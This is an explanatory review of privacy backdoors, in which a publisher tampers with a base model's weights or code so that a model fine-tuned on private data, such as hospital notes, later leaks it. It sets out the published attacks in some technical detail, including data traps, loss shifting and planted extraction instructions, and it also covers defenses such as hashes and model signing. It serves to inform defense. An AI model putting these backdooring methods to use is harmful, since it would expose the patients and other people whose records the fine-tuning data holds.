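# Safeguards for fine-tuning private data on untrusted third-party base models

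## How a downloaded model can expose the data it is fine-tuned on

Fine-tuning means taking a machine-learning model that someone else has trained, called the *base model*, and training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Few organizations can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so most download a base model from a *model hub*, a public site where anyone with an account can upload models for others to use, and fine-tune it on their own records. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives medical records and confidential legal documents as examples, and notes that fine-tuning data is typically more sensitive than the data used to train the base model.

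In early 2024, three research groups independently showed that whoever prepares a base model can tamper with it so that the fine-tuned version leaks the records used to fine-tune it. This kind of tampering is called a *privacy backdoor*. The *publisher* is the person or organization that released the base model. A dishonest publisher needs no access to the records, or to the machines that hold them, during training.

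### From the download to the leak

*PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses a hospital as its example. Suppose the hospital wants a model that can summarize patient notes. It downloads a suitable base model from Hugging Face, the best-known model hub. The download contains a large file of numbers, a configuration file, and often some program code that has to run before the model will load. Staff copy all of this to a machine with no internet connection and fine-tune the model there on several years of notes. The hospital keeps the notes in the building but puts the fine-tuned model on a server, and gives other hospitals, which lack the expertise to build one, an interface for sending it text and getting text back.

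| Party | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Original publisher | The base model, its code and its instructions, up to release | The hospital's data and training run |
| Re-uploader (someone who posts a copy of another publisher's model) | The copy, including any changes to it, and the name it carries | The original publisher's page |
| Hub | Storage, accounts, and which uploads stay online | What publishers did to a model before uploading it |
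| Hospital | The choice of model, the notes, the training scripts, who may query the result | Anything that happened to the model before the download |

The attacker might be the model's original publisher, a re-uploader, or an outsider who breaks into the hub. In each case, the attacker controls the model before the download, has no control during training, and then queries the fine-tuned model as an ordinary user.

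People routinely re-upload models, mostly openly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 that were labeled as having had their safety filters removed. But Liu and colleagues list three ways a careful user could end up with an impostor: a typing error in the model's name, a package with the legitimate name and a higher version number, or a break-in at the repository. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported mass substitution of well-known models on the site, where one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a breach of its production infrastructure in July 2026.

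None of this shows that a privacy backdoor has been found in the wild. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid an ordinary Windows trojan in the model files. A search for hidden programs would miss a model whose only fault is in its weights.

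The hospital's offline machine protects against theft over the network, but not against this attack, because the tampering happens before the download and the leak happens after deployment. The hospital's own training run stores traces of the notes in the model, which the hospital then opens to queries. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with tampered model code in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. They assumed an isolated training machine and an attacker who could only read the finished model's text replies, and they still recovered over 98% of the targeted secrets, such as passwords and keys, character for character. Nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models they surveyed on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied with the model.

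The attacker has to find the right server. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often name their base model, and that when they don't, a publisher can still recognize models fine-tuned from its own if it has planted a second, hidden response that identifies them. The attacker also needs permission to send queries. In the hospital's case, that means an account at one of the partner hospitals, which is harder to get than access to a public website.

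### How training stores data in a model

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what output it produces for a given input. The *loss* measures how wrong the model is on one training example. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next: a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The *gradient* is a list with one entry per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give a rule for one step that amounts to

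$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_{z \in B} \nabla L(\theta, z)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights before the step and $\theta'$ for the weights after it, $B$ for a small batch of examples, $L(\theta, z)$ for the loss on one example $z$, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the step size.

The gradient depends on both the patient note and the current weights, so the same note will produce different updates in two different base models. Whoever chose the starting weights therefore influences what information each note leaves in the model, and where, without seeing the note. With ordinary weights, the traces of many notes mix together, though some can still be read. An attacker plants a privacy backdoor by designing the starting weights, or the code that computes with them, to make these traces clearer or easier to find.

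### What an attacker can see, and what it can learn

An attacker with *white-box access* can read the fine-tuned model's weights, as would be possible if the hospital published its model or someone copied the file. An attacker with *black-box access* can only send queries and see the outputs. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes an attack that writes whole training examples into the weights. The attack needed white-box access for its most powerful results, and with queries alone it could extract data only from simple models.

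"Black-box" attacks differ in how much access they need, though. Liu and colleagues let their attacker obtain the loss on any chosen text, which requires an interface that reveals the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, used only the generated text, which every chatbot shows. A hospital that reads "black-box attack" in a paper should check what access the attack needs before deciding whether its own interface provides it.

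An attacker can try to learn two kinds of things about the fine-tuning data. *Membership inference* is working out whether a given record was in the training data, when the attacker already has the record or a good guess at it. If all the hospital's training notes came from an HIV clinic, membership reveals the patient's diagnosis. The simplest version uses the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was one of them. *Data extraction* is recovering the content of records that the attacker did not have. Zhang and colleagues recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word, with no prior information about the dataset.

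Average accuracy is a misleading measure of membership inference. Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier and found it right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was good at identifying images the model had not seen, which is little use to someone trying to identify patients in the training data. Carlini and colleagues argued for measuring how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members, and *LeakBoost (2026)*, an attack paper, still treats this as the convention.

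The measure used from here on is the *detection rate at 1% false alarms*. Suppose an attacker has the records of 2,000 patients, 1,000 of whom were in the training data, and sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags only 10 of the other 1,000 as members. The detection rate is the share of the 1,000 true members it correctly flags at that threshold. Random guessing would correctly flag about 10. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) measured this rate on MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. The rate was 2.4% with a clean base model, or 24 patients in the example, and 93.3% with a tampered one, or 933 patients.

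Wen and colleagues' attacker, however, had picked its target records beforehand and tampered with the model around them. The rate also doesn't reflect how common members are. An attacker who tests 100,000 non-members at a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly identify 1,000 of them as members, more than the 933 members it identifies correctly.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

How much of the base model the hospital trains also matters. *Full fine-tuning* may change every weight and produces a new model as large as the old one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the base model and trains a small correction alongside it.

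A weight matrix $W$ with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has $4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$ entries, and full fine-tuning can alter all of them. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and replaces it in the model with $W + BA$, where $B$ has 4096 rows and 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows and 4096 columns. The 8 is the *rank*, which the user chooses. The number of trained entries is the rank times the sum of the two dimensions, which is $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$, or about 0.4% of the full matrix, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models (2023)* sets out for these same sizes. $B$ starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the base model. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$ and run the result as a single matrix.

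LoRA freezes the base model's weights, so an attack can't store patient notes in them. Feng and Tramèr's data-stealing attack assumes full fine-tuning, and they left LoRA to future work. Other attacks can still work, because the frozen weights process every note and affect the gradient that reaches $A$ and $B$. Li and colleagues got their 98% result with LoRA as the default setting.

### Privacy backdoors and behavior backdoors

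Most writing on backdoors in AI models concerns a threat other than data exposure, in which a model behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, a particular word or pattern. The model then does what the attacker wants, such as misclassifying an image or writing insecure code. The attacker chooses the bad output in advance, and the backdoor is complete when the model is released, so a tester who happened to try the right trigger would see it work.

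Unlike other backdoors, a privacy backdoor must reveal information that its maker does not yet have. Zhang and colleagues stress this difference because their model must reproduce queries from the victim's later training, which the publisher has never seen. Before fine-tuning, the model contains no patient data, so no test of the downloaded model can catch it leaking any. Some privacy backdoors also have no trigger. The one built by Wen and colleagues shifts the model's loss on the target records, and the fine-tuned model still gives ordinary answers.

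A behavior backdoor can involve private information without being a privacy backdoor. *Privacy Collapse (2026)* describes models that keep information confidential on normal prompts but disclose far more when the prompt opens with a set marker word. The trigger makes the model disclose information it is handling at the time, but does not recover the records it learned from. The US standards institute, NIST, also separates the two subjects in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which lists backdoor poisoning under poisoning attacks, and membership inference and data reconstruction under privacy attacks. A privacy backdoor belongs under both headings, so a security team that checks one heading at a time could easily miss it.

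### Where protection could come from

Supporters of verifying the source want the hospital to download only from a publisher it has reason to trust and to confirm that the files are the ones that publisher released. Supporters of inspecting and cleaning the weights want it to test the model for tampering, whoever released it, and try to remove what it finds. Limiting training and access means letting fewer weights change and fewer people query the result, so that a backdoor has less room to store data and there are fewer ways to extract it. Supporters of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model, want a guarantee that holds whatever weights the training started from.

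A hospital could do all four, though doing so has drawbacks. People disagree about which of them it can rely on, because they disagree about whether checks still work against a publisher who expects them, how strict a privacy guarantee has to be, and how much the hospital must still trust the publisher after everything else is in place.

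## How the published attacks work

Three papers from early 2024, by Wen and colleagues, Feng and Tramèr, and Liu and colleagues, describe attacks that tamper with a base model's weights so that the fine-tuned model leaks more about its training data. Previously, an attacker with this goal usually had to slip bad records into the data or tamper with the training program. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits Wen and colleagues with the move to the weights and points out that slipping records in is hard when the victim trains on carefully curated private data. The 2024 attacks target individual records, while an earlier attack that also tampered with a base model sought only a general fact about the later training data, such as whether it included images with a certain attribute.

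### Writing a record into the weights

Feng and Tramèr's attack is the most literal of the three, because it leaves a copy of a training example in the weights. They call the device a *data trap*. Its core is a *ReLU unit*, one of the simplest parts of a neural network. The unit multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number, the *bias*. If the total is positive the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero:

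$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights and $b$ the bias. When the total is negative, a small change to $w$ or $b$ makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the unit alone. When the total is positive the unit fires. Let $g$ stand for how fast the loss rises as the unit's output rises. Raising the bias a little raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is $g$. Raising one of the weights a little raises the output by that amount times the matching number in the input, so the gradient for the weights is $g$ times $x$:

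$$\nabla_w L = g\,x, \qquad \nabla_b L = g, \qquad \frac{\nabla_w L}{\nabla_b L} = x$$

Dividing one gradient by the other gives back the input exactly.

Feng and Tramèr took this step from earlier attacks on *federated learning*, in which several parties train a shared model by sending gradients to a central server. A dishonest server can do the division as soon as it receives the gradients. The publisher of a downloaded model never sees the gradients and at best can compare the finished weights with the ones it released. That comparison is enough if the unit has fired only once, because the training step multiplies both gradients by the same learning rate, which cancels out in the division.

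If the input is $(0.2, 0.8)$, the gradient $g$ is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, training changes the weights by $-0.1 \times 5 \times (0.2, 0.8) = (-0.1, -0.4)$ and the bias by $-0.1 \times 5 = -0.5$. Dividing the weight change by the bias change recovers the input, $(0.2, 0.8)$.

If the unit fires again later, on the input $(0.6, 0.4)$ with a gradient of 3, the changes add up to $(-0.28, -0.52)$ for the weights and $-0.8$ for the bias. The division then gives $(0.35, 0.65)$, which matches neither record. Fine-tuning runs for thousands of steps, so an ordinary unit would end up with an unreadable blend of records. The attack therefore needs a unit that stops firing after the first time.

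The same update can shut it. After the unit has captured $x$, its total on any later input $x'$ is

$$w' \cdot x' + b' = (w \cdot x' + b) - \eta g\,(x \cdot x' + 1)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If every number in every input lies between 0 and 1, the last bracket is at least 1, so a positive $g$ lowers the total for every possible input. Suppose the unit in the example started with weights $(0.5, 1)$ and a bias of $-0.8$. Its total on the captured input was 0.1, so it fired. Afterwards the weights are $(0.4, 0.6)$ and the bias is $-1.3$, and the highest total that any input can now reach is $0.4 + 0.6 - 1.3 = -0.3$. The unit can't fire again, and it holds its record until the end of training.

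All this depends on $g$ being positive and large. Feng and Tramèr studied classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed number of classes, and they connected the trap to the model's output through a very large weight. When the trap fires, it overrides the rest of the model and forces the answer to one class. That class is random because the victim adds a new final layer with random weights before fine-tuning. If the forced answer is wrong, training pushes the unit's output down hard and the trap shuts. With $C$ classes, the forced answer is wrong with probability of about $1 - 1/C$, or 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. If the forced answer is right, the update opens the trap wider, it fires repeatedly, and the record is usually lost. A model with 64 well-adjusted traps and ten classes should therefore capture about 58 records.

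The attacker also has to set how easily each trap fires. It should fire on at least one record in the whole dataset but rarely on two in the same batch. For 10,000 records in batches of 32, each trap should fire on more than one record in 10,000 but far fewer than one in 32. This range is wide, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of what the data will look like.

Feng and Tramèr first built traps into a small three-layer network and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Most of the images they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals. Larger models were harder to attack. Most current language models are *transformers*, which cut their input into *tokens* (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and pass each one through the same units separately, so a simple trap would catch one word from each of many sentences. Feng and Tramèr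 solved this by labeling every token with its position and an average of the whole input, and by building groups of traps that fire together on one input or not at all. They gave up part of the original model's capacity to make room for these additions.

The attack was tested on an image model, ViT-B/32, and a text model, BERT-base. The image model was fine-tuned on Caltech 101, a collection of photographs of objects, and the attack recovered recognizable grayscale pictures from it. The text model was fine-tuned on TREC-50 to sort questions into categories, and the attack recovered questions such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", sometimes with stray words at the end. Across the tests, the attack recovered dozens of training examples.

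The traps lowered accuracy to 83% for the image model and 78% for the text model, though Feng and Tramèr suggest that a publisher could make up the difference by releasing a larger model. A trap that fails to shut can also ruin a transformer, so they used fewer traps than there were classes and reported only the runs in which the model still worked. They assumed that a victim whose run failed would try again with different settings.

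The attack recovers only dozens of records from a whole dataset, but each is nearly complete, and the attacker doesn't need to guess its contents beforehand. The hospital's model writes summaries, but Feng and Tramèr did not test a model that generates text, and their argument for why the trap shuts relies on a classifier with a new, random final layer.

Their extraction by queries alone was even more limited. They recovered a CIFAR-10 image from the small network in under 10,000 queries by varying one input number at a time and finding the point where the trap switched on. Zhang and colleagues object that doing this to a text model would require feeding arbitrary numbers into its first layer, which nobody can do through a chat interface.

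With LoRA, an attacker can't simply move the data trap to the small trained matrices, because they typically have no ReLU-like step after them. Two later attacks adapted the idea to fine-tuning with a frozen base model, but they work in federated learning, where the attacker is the server and sees the gradients. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) attacked adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into the model. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) attacked LoRA.

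In MineGrad, the server sends users a tampered base model and tampered LoRA matrices. The base model adds to each token a position label about a hundred times larger than ordinary token values. The gradient for each column of the LoRA matrix $B$ is then a weighted average of all the tokens, with almost all the weight on one token, which the server can read off. The server can recover at most as many tokens from each layer as the LoRA rank, so the attack uses every layer but the last. At rank 8 in a 12-layer model, the limit would be 88 tokens. Sami and colleagues concede that the tampering may spoil the training, but argue that users in federated learning seldom watch their training loss.

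A hospital that trains alone doesn't send gradients to anyone, so MineGrad does not threaten it directly. Hospitals that train a shared model through an outside company's server would be exposed, whether or not they use LoRA.

### Making the members stand out

Membership inference only has to determine whether a record was in the training data, but this is hard when records from the same source resemble each other. *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots the losses of members and similar non-members before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The two groups looked the same before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the members' losses, but it also lowered the non-members', because a model that trains on some news articles gets better at predicting news articles in general. The two groups therefore still overlapped heavily.

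Wen and colleagues reduce the overlap by choosing where the target records start. Their attacker has a list of records it wants to ask about and a set of ordinary data. Before releasing the base model, it trains the model to minimize

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{ordinary}} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{targets}}$$

where each $L$ is an average loss and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term keeps the model good at its normal work, so that people will want to use it. The minus sign makes the model unusually bad at the targets.

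Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tampered model has a loss of 9 on each of two patients' notes, where a clean model would have a loss of 3. The hospital fine-tunes the model on the first patient's notes but not the second's. Training might lower the first loss to 2.5, while general improvement lowers the second only to 7. With a clean model, the losses might have ended at 2.4 and 2.7, and the attacker would have had to guess whose notes were used.

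This worked well on CLIP, a model that links images with text, but much less well on language models. For those, Wen and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus, so that the base model memorizes all the targets before release. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of the targets that are in the dataset, while it gradually forgets the rest and their losses rise. It is unclear why language models need the opposite treatment. An early draft suggested that their loss is harder to push up, but the published version says only that the two kinds of model may memorize differently.

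These are the detection rates at 1% false alarms that Wen and colleagues published:

| Records tested | Base model | Clean | Tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CLIP | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, with more classes) | CLIP | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | CLIP | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Invented names, addresses and phone numbers | GPT-Neo-125M | 24.2% | 96.3% |
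| ai4Privacy (personal details) | GPT-Neo-125M | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Invented diagnoses among MIMIC-IV hospital records | ClinicalBERT | 56.0% | 91.0% |

The tampering barely affects the models' ordinary performance. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the tampered model was 74.79% accurate and the clean one 74.95%. In the ai4Privacy test, the tampered and clean language models had equal losses on held-out text, both before and after fine-tuning.

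The MIMIC-IV figures replace the 2.4% and 93.3% of the early draft. For a hospital, they mean that in a group of 1,000 members, an attacker would find 560 without any tampering and 910 with it, so most of the leak would occur even if the publisher were honest. The targets in this test were *canaries*, artificial records planted in the training data to measure leakage, each pairing a made-up name with a rare disease. In the ai4Privacy test, Wen and colleagues repeated each planted record ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes it easier to memorize. A patient whose details appear once, in ordinary wording, would probably be harder to detect.

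In the MIMIC-IV test, the tampering had the side effect of lowering ClinicalBERT's loss on the held-out data from 4.52 to 1.48 before any fine-tuning. A hospital that tried both versions and chose the one with the lower loss would have picked the tampered model.

An attacker might not need the exact list of records. In the draft's ablation tests, Wen and colleagues also looked at untargeted ai4Privacy records from the same collection as the targets. The detection rate for these was 66.4%, compared with 87.4% for the targets and 4.9% with a clean model. Targeting more records raised the rate, and it stayed high after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning. Larger models, up to 2.7 billion parameters, mostly leaked more.

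Rashid and colleagues widen the same gap by a different method. The attacker makes noisy copies of its candidate records by changing some of the characters or words, then raises the base model's loss on the copies. It stops before the loss on ordinary text passes a set limit, so the model remains useful. When the victim then fine-tunes on the true records, the model fits them more tightly than it otherwise would. This is the reverse of training on slightly altered copies of a text alongside the original, a standard way to keep a model from memorizing the original too closely.

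Rashid and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, using news abstracts and Wikipedia text with personal details mixed in. It beat the existing methods in almost all settings and also improved extraction. They present their attacker as weaker and more realistic than earlier ones, but to extract a training record, the attacker must already have its beginning, by default the first 20%, and then recovers the rest. Someone who knows a patient's name and admission date might have that much if the hospital's notes all open in the same way, but an outsider who knows nothing about the notes would not.

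Feng and Tramèr can remove the overlap between members and non-members for a single record. They build a unit that fires only on the target record, so its weights change only if that record is in the training data. The attacker then queries the trained model on the record and checks whether the output has changed. They report 100% accuracy, but each backdoor targets only one record.

### Changing how much the model has already memorized

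Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has only an *auxiliary dataset*, not a list of targets. This dataset contains the same kind of text as the victim's data but none of the same records. For the hospital, it could be another hospital's notes. The attacker trains a clean base model on this text and releases the result, so the model has already partly learned this kind of material before the hospital starts training.

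How much the attacker should train the base model beforehand depends on how the hospital decides when to stop fine-tuning. If the hospital trains for a fixed number of passes over the notes, the attacker does best with an *accelerated* model, which has already learned the general style and will use more of those passes to memorize particular notes. If the hospital stops once performance on held-out notes is good enough, the attacker prefers a *lagging* model, which needs more passes over the notes to get there. In a test on Enron emails with the language model GPT-2, the accelerated model had been trained for five passes over the auxiliary data and the lagging model for one.

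The publisher can't choose the hospital's stopping rule, but it can recommend one. Model pages on hubs usually include instructions, and Liu and colleagues' attacker uses them to suggest a stopping rule and sometimes a fine-tuning method. These suggestions look legitimate because many honest publishers recommend the same settings, and the instructions are harmless without the matching weights.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack multiplied the detection rate by 8 on Enron emails, 131 on PubMed medical abstracts and 36 on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. These results are hard to compare with Wen and colleagues' because the false-alarm rate is a hundred times stricter and the multiples are hard to interpret without the original detection rates. If the attack did no better than random guessing on the clean model, a 131-fold increase would mean finding about 1.3% of members.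 But at that threshold nearly every record the attacker identified as a member would be one, provided members are not extremely rare in the group tested, and that could be enough to expose a few patients with near certainty.

The attack also made the model output rarely repeated passages of the training data about ten times as often. Liu and colleagues warn that if an organization has published records with names and addresses masked, and later fine-tunes on the originals, an attacker can use the surrounding text to extract the masked details.

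### Training the model to repeat its fine-tuning data

In the 2024 attacks, the attacker needed the model's weights, candidate records, or both similar data and an interface that returned probabilities. The attack by Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised for ICLR 2026) needs none of these. The attacker asks the fine-tuned model for its training data in a particular way, and the model writes it out.

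The published attacks recover the queries from chat-style fine-tuning data, where each example has a *query* from the user and a *response* from the assistant. In the hospital's case, the query would be the patient note, which is the sensitive part, and the response would be its summary.

Before release, the publisher adds a second kind of example to the model's training. Each example contains a special instruction to output a query seen in training that begins with a given word. The correct answer is an exact copy of a real query from the publisher's own data, or a refusal if no query in that data begins with that word. Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the reward increases with how much of a real query the model reproduces, counting from the query's beginning.

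Zhang and colleagues give a two-part explanation for why the attack works on the hospital's data, which the publisher has never seen. First, many fine-tuning programs, including Hugging Face's TRL library with its default settings, compute the loss on the query as well as the response, so the model learns to predict queries too. This doesn't normally expose the queries, because in a chat interface the user writes the queries and the model writes only responses. Second, the backdoor makes the model respond to the special instruction with the text it predicts a user would write, which after the hospital's fine-tuning is a patient note.

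Some evidence for this comes from comparing two sets of probabilities the model gives, one for the next word of a user's query that begins with "Please" and one for its own reply to the special instruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.61 in the clean model and 0.11 in the tampered model.

The experiments used four base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The publisher's data was 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions. The victim's data was 5,000 examples from either Dolly, a set of general instructions, or a finance dataset. Over 99% of the victim's queries were absent from the publisher's data. The tampered models did as well as clean ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and slightly better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

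To extract the data, the attacker needs words that the victim's queries begin with, and these are easy to guess. The 50 most common opening words in public datasets covered 88.5% of the Dolly queries and 96.4% of the finance ones. The attacker tries each word, drops those that the model mostly refuses, and collects 2,000 replies for each remaining word. The 76.3% recovery rate comes from this practical setting. When the attacker knew all the true opening words in advance, the recovery rate for Qwen2.5-32B was 94.9%.

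Other settings gave lower figures. In one test on Dolly, the tampered Qwen2.5-7B revealed 39.6% of the queries, while a clean copy given the same instruction revealed 9.1%. So someone with the right instruction can extract some of the data even without a backdoor.

The attacker also collects a lot of invented text. Sampling 2,000 replies for each of 50 opening words produces up to 100,000 replies, for a dataset of 5,000 queries. On average, only about 20% to 50% of a reply matched the start of a true query. True queries tend to recur, which helps identify them, but the attacker has no sure way to tell a real query from a plausible invention. This is a serious limit for patient notes, since an invented diagnosis reads just like a real one. Notes are also much longer than typical instructions, and an attacker could not predict how they open from public instruction datasets.

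Li and colleagues argue that this type of attack is also poorly suited to stealing passwords, keys and identity numbers. These are random strings, so no natural opening leads up to them, and they make up so little of the data (about 0.37% of one dataset the researchers measured) that ordinary training hardly memorizes them. Their own attack overcomes this with malicious model code that searches for such strings during training and attaches a check code to each one, so the attacker can confirm what it has stolen. Li and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but their argument fits how Zhang and colleagues' backdoor works, because the backdoor makes the model repeat what it has memorized and does not determine what it memorizes.

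### What each attack needs

The attacks rely on different things, so a measure that stops one may not stop another. An interface that returned only text would hide the loss, which the attacks by Wen et al. and Liu et al. rely on, but would not hinder the attack by Zhang et al. Keeping the weights secret prevents an attacker from using the data trap to recover text from a model like BERT, but does not protect against most of the other attacks.

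| Attack | Access after fine-tuning | Knowledge of the data | Type of fine-tuning | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr, data trap | The weights; queries suffice only for very simple models | A rough idea of what the inputs look like | Full, for classification | Dozens of nearly complete examples |
| Feng and Tramèr, single-record backdoor | Queries that return class scores | The target record | Classification | Whether that record was in the data |
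| Wen and colleagues | Queries that return probabilities | The target records, or others from the same collection | Full, LoRA and others | Whether each record was in the data |
| Liu and colleagues | Queries that return the loss on a chosen text | Similar data, with no records in common | Several, including adapters | Membership, and some passages word for word |
| Rashid and colleagues | Queries that return text, plus the loss for membership | Candidate records, or the beginnings of real ones | Full and LoRA | Membership, or the rest of each record |
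| Zhang and colleagues | Queries that return text | None; common opening words are enough | Chat-style, with the loss computed on queries | Up to 76.3% of queries word for word, mixed with invented ones |
| Sami and colleagues, MineGrad | The gradients, during training | None | LoRA in federated learning | Tokens of the training examples, limited by the rank |

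## The case for relying on a verified source

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of shared software, wants publishers to sign their models cryptographically and users to check the signatures. Google and the chipmaker Nvidia helped design the system. On this view, a hospital should choose a publisher it has good reason to trust and then check that nobody changed the model between the publisher and the hospital.

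The case for relying on a verified source assumes that tampering is more likely after a model's release than before it. A large company that releases a base model has a reputation to protect, and many outsiders study its releases. Between the company and the hospital there are re-uploaders, look-alike accounts and the hub's own servers, and an attacker at any of these points has much less to lose. Adding a privacy backdoor to someone else's model also takes little training. Wen and colleagues tampered with GPT-Neo in just 3,000 training steps. They assume that their attacker starts from an existing clean model, because training a large one from scratch costs too much. Such an attacker produces an altered copy of a model whose original is still available, so anyone who compares the two files will find that they differ.

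Users can make this comparison without downloading both files. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often called a checksum. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and a tiny change to one of seven billion weights produces a completely different string. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Wen and colleagues recommend, as a short-term measure, that developers of base models publish checksums and that users insist on them. This would at least make altered re-uploads harder to pass off as the original.

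Unlike inspecting the weights, a hash check doesn't require knowing what a backdoor looks like. It works equally well against a data trap, a shifted loss and an attack that nobody has published yet. An attacker who expects the check can't get around it by tampering more subtly, because any change alters the hash.

But if the hospital gets the checksum from the same page as the download link, an intruder who can replace the file can replace the checksum too. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a stored hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, not that they were the right bytes to begin with. Signatures are meant to solve this problem.

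### How model signing works

A publisher signs a model with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives everyone the matching public key. Anyone can then check the signature using only the public key, but producing a valid signature requires the private key.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format that OpenSSF developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. It works like this:

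1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and any program code.
2. The tool lists the path and hash of each file in a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, known as a *detached signature*, and leaves the model files as they were.
5. The hospital downloads the model and the signature file. Its own copy of the tool hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature on the manifest.

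In symbols, if the model consists of files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ at paths $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and $H$ is the hash function, the publisher computes

$$M = \big[(p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\big], \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, M)$$

The hospital builds its own manifest $M'$ from the files it received. It accepts the model only if $M' = M$ and $\sigma$ is a valid signature on $M$ under the public key.

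Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on a small IBM language model. Verification succeeded after the model was signed, but failed after the configuration file was deleted, even though the weights were unchanged.

Signing the whole list also prevents an attacker from combining weights from one release with code from another. If publishers signed each file separately, every file in such a mix would still pass. The manifest covers written instructions too, as long as they are in the folder. A re-uploader who added a stopping rule to the model's instructions, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues, would break the signature.

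None of this helps unless the hospital knows whose signature to expect. With ordinary keys, the hospital has to obtain the publisher's public key, or a certificate containing it, from a source it trusts, and the publisher has to guard its private key for years.

Sigstore, a signing service that grew out of open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub or company account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account. The tool signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a public log. To verify the model, the hospital enters the account name and login provider it expects. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log lets a company monitor what is signed in its name, so a rogue insider can't secretly release a model as the company's.

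Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default because its public log also rules out showing different users different versions. This matters for privacy backdoors because an attacker who wants one hospital's notes would prefer to give that hospital a backdoored copy and everyone else the clean model. The backdoored copy would need its own log entry, which the real publisher could notice. But the publisher has to be monitoring the log, and may not notice the entry until after the hospital has finished training.

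### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia has signed all of its own models in NGC, its model catalog, since March 2025. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major model hub to offer this. Signed models carry a "Signed" badge. To check a model's signature, the user installs a separate tool, downloads the model and the signature, fetches Nvidia's certificate, and runs a verification command.

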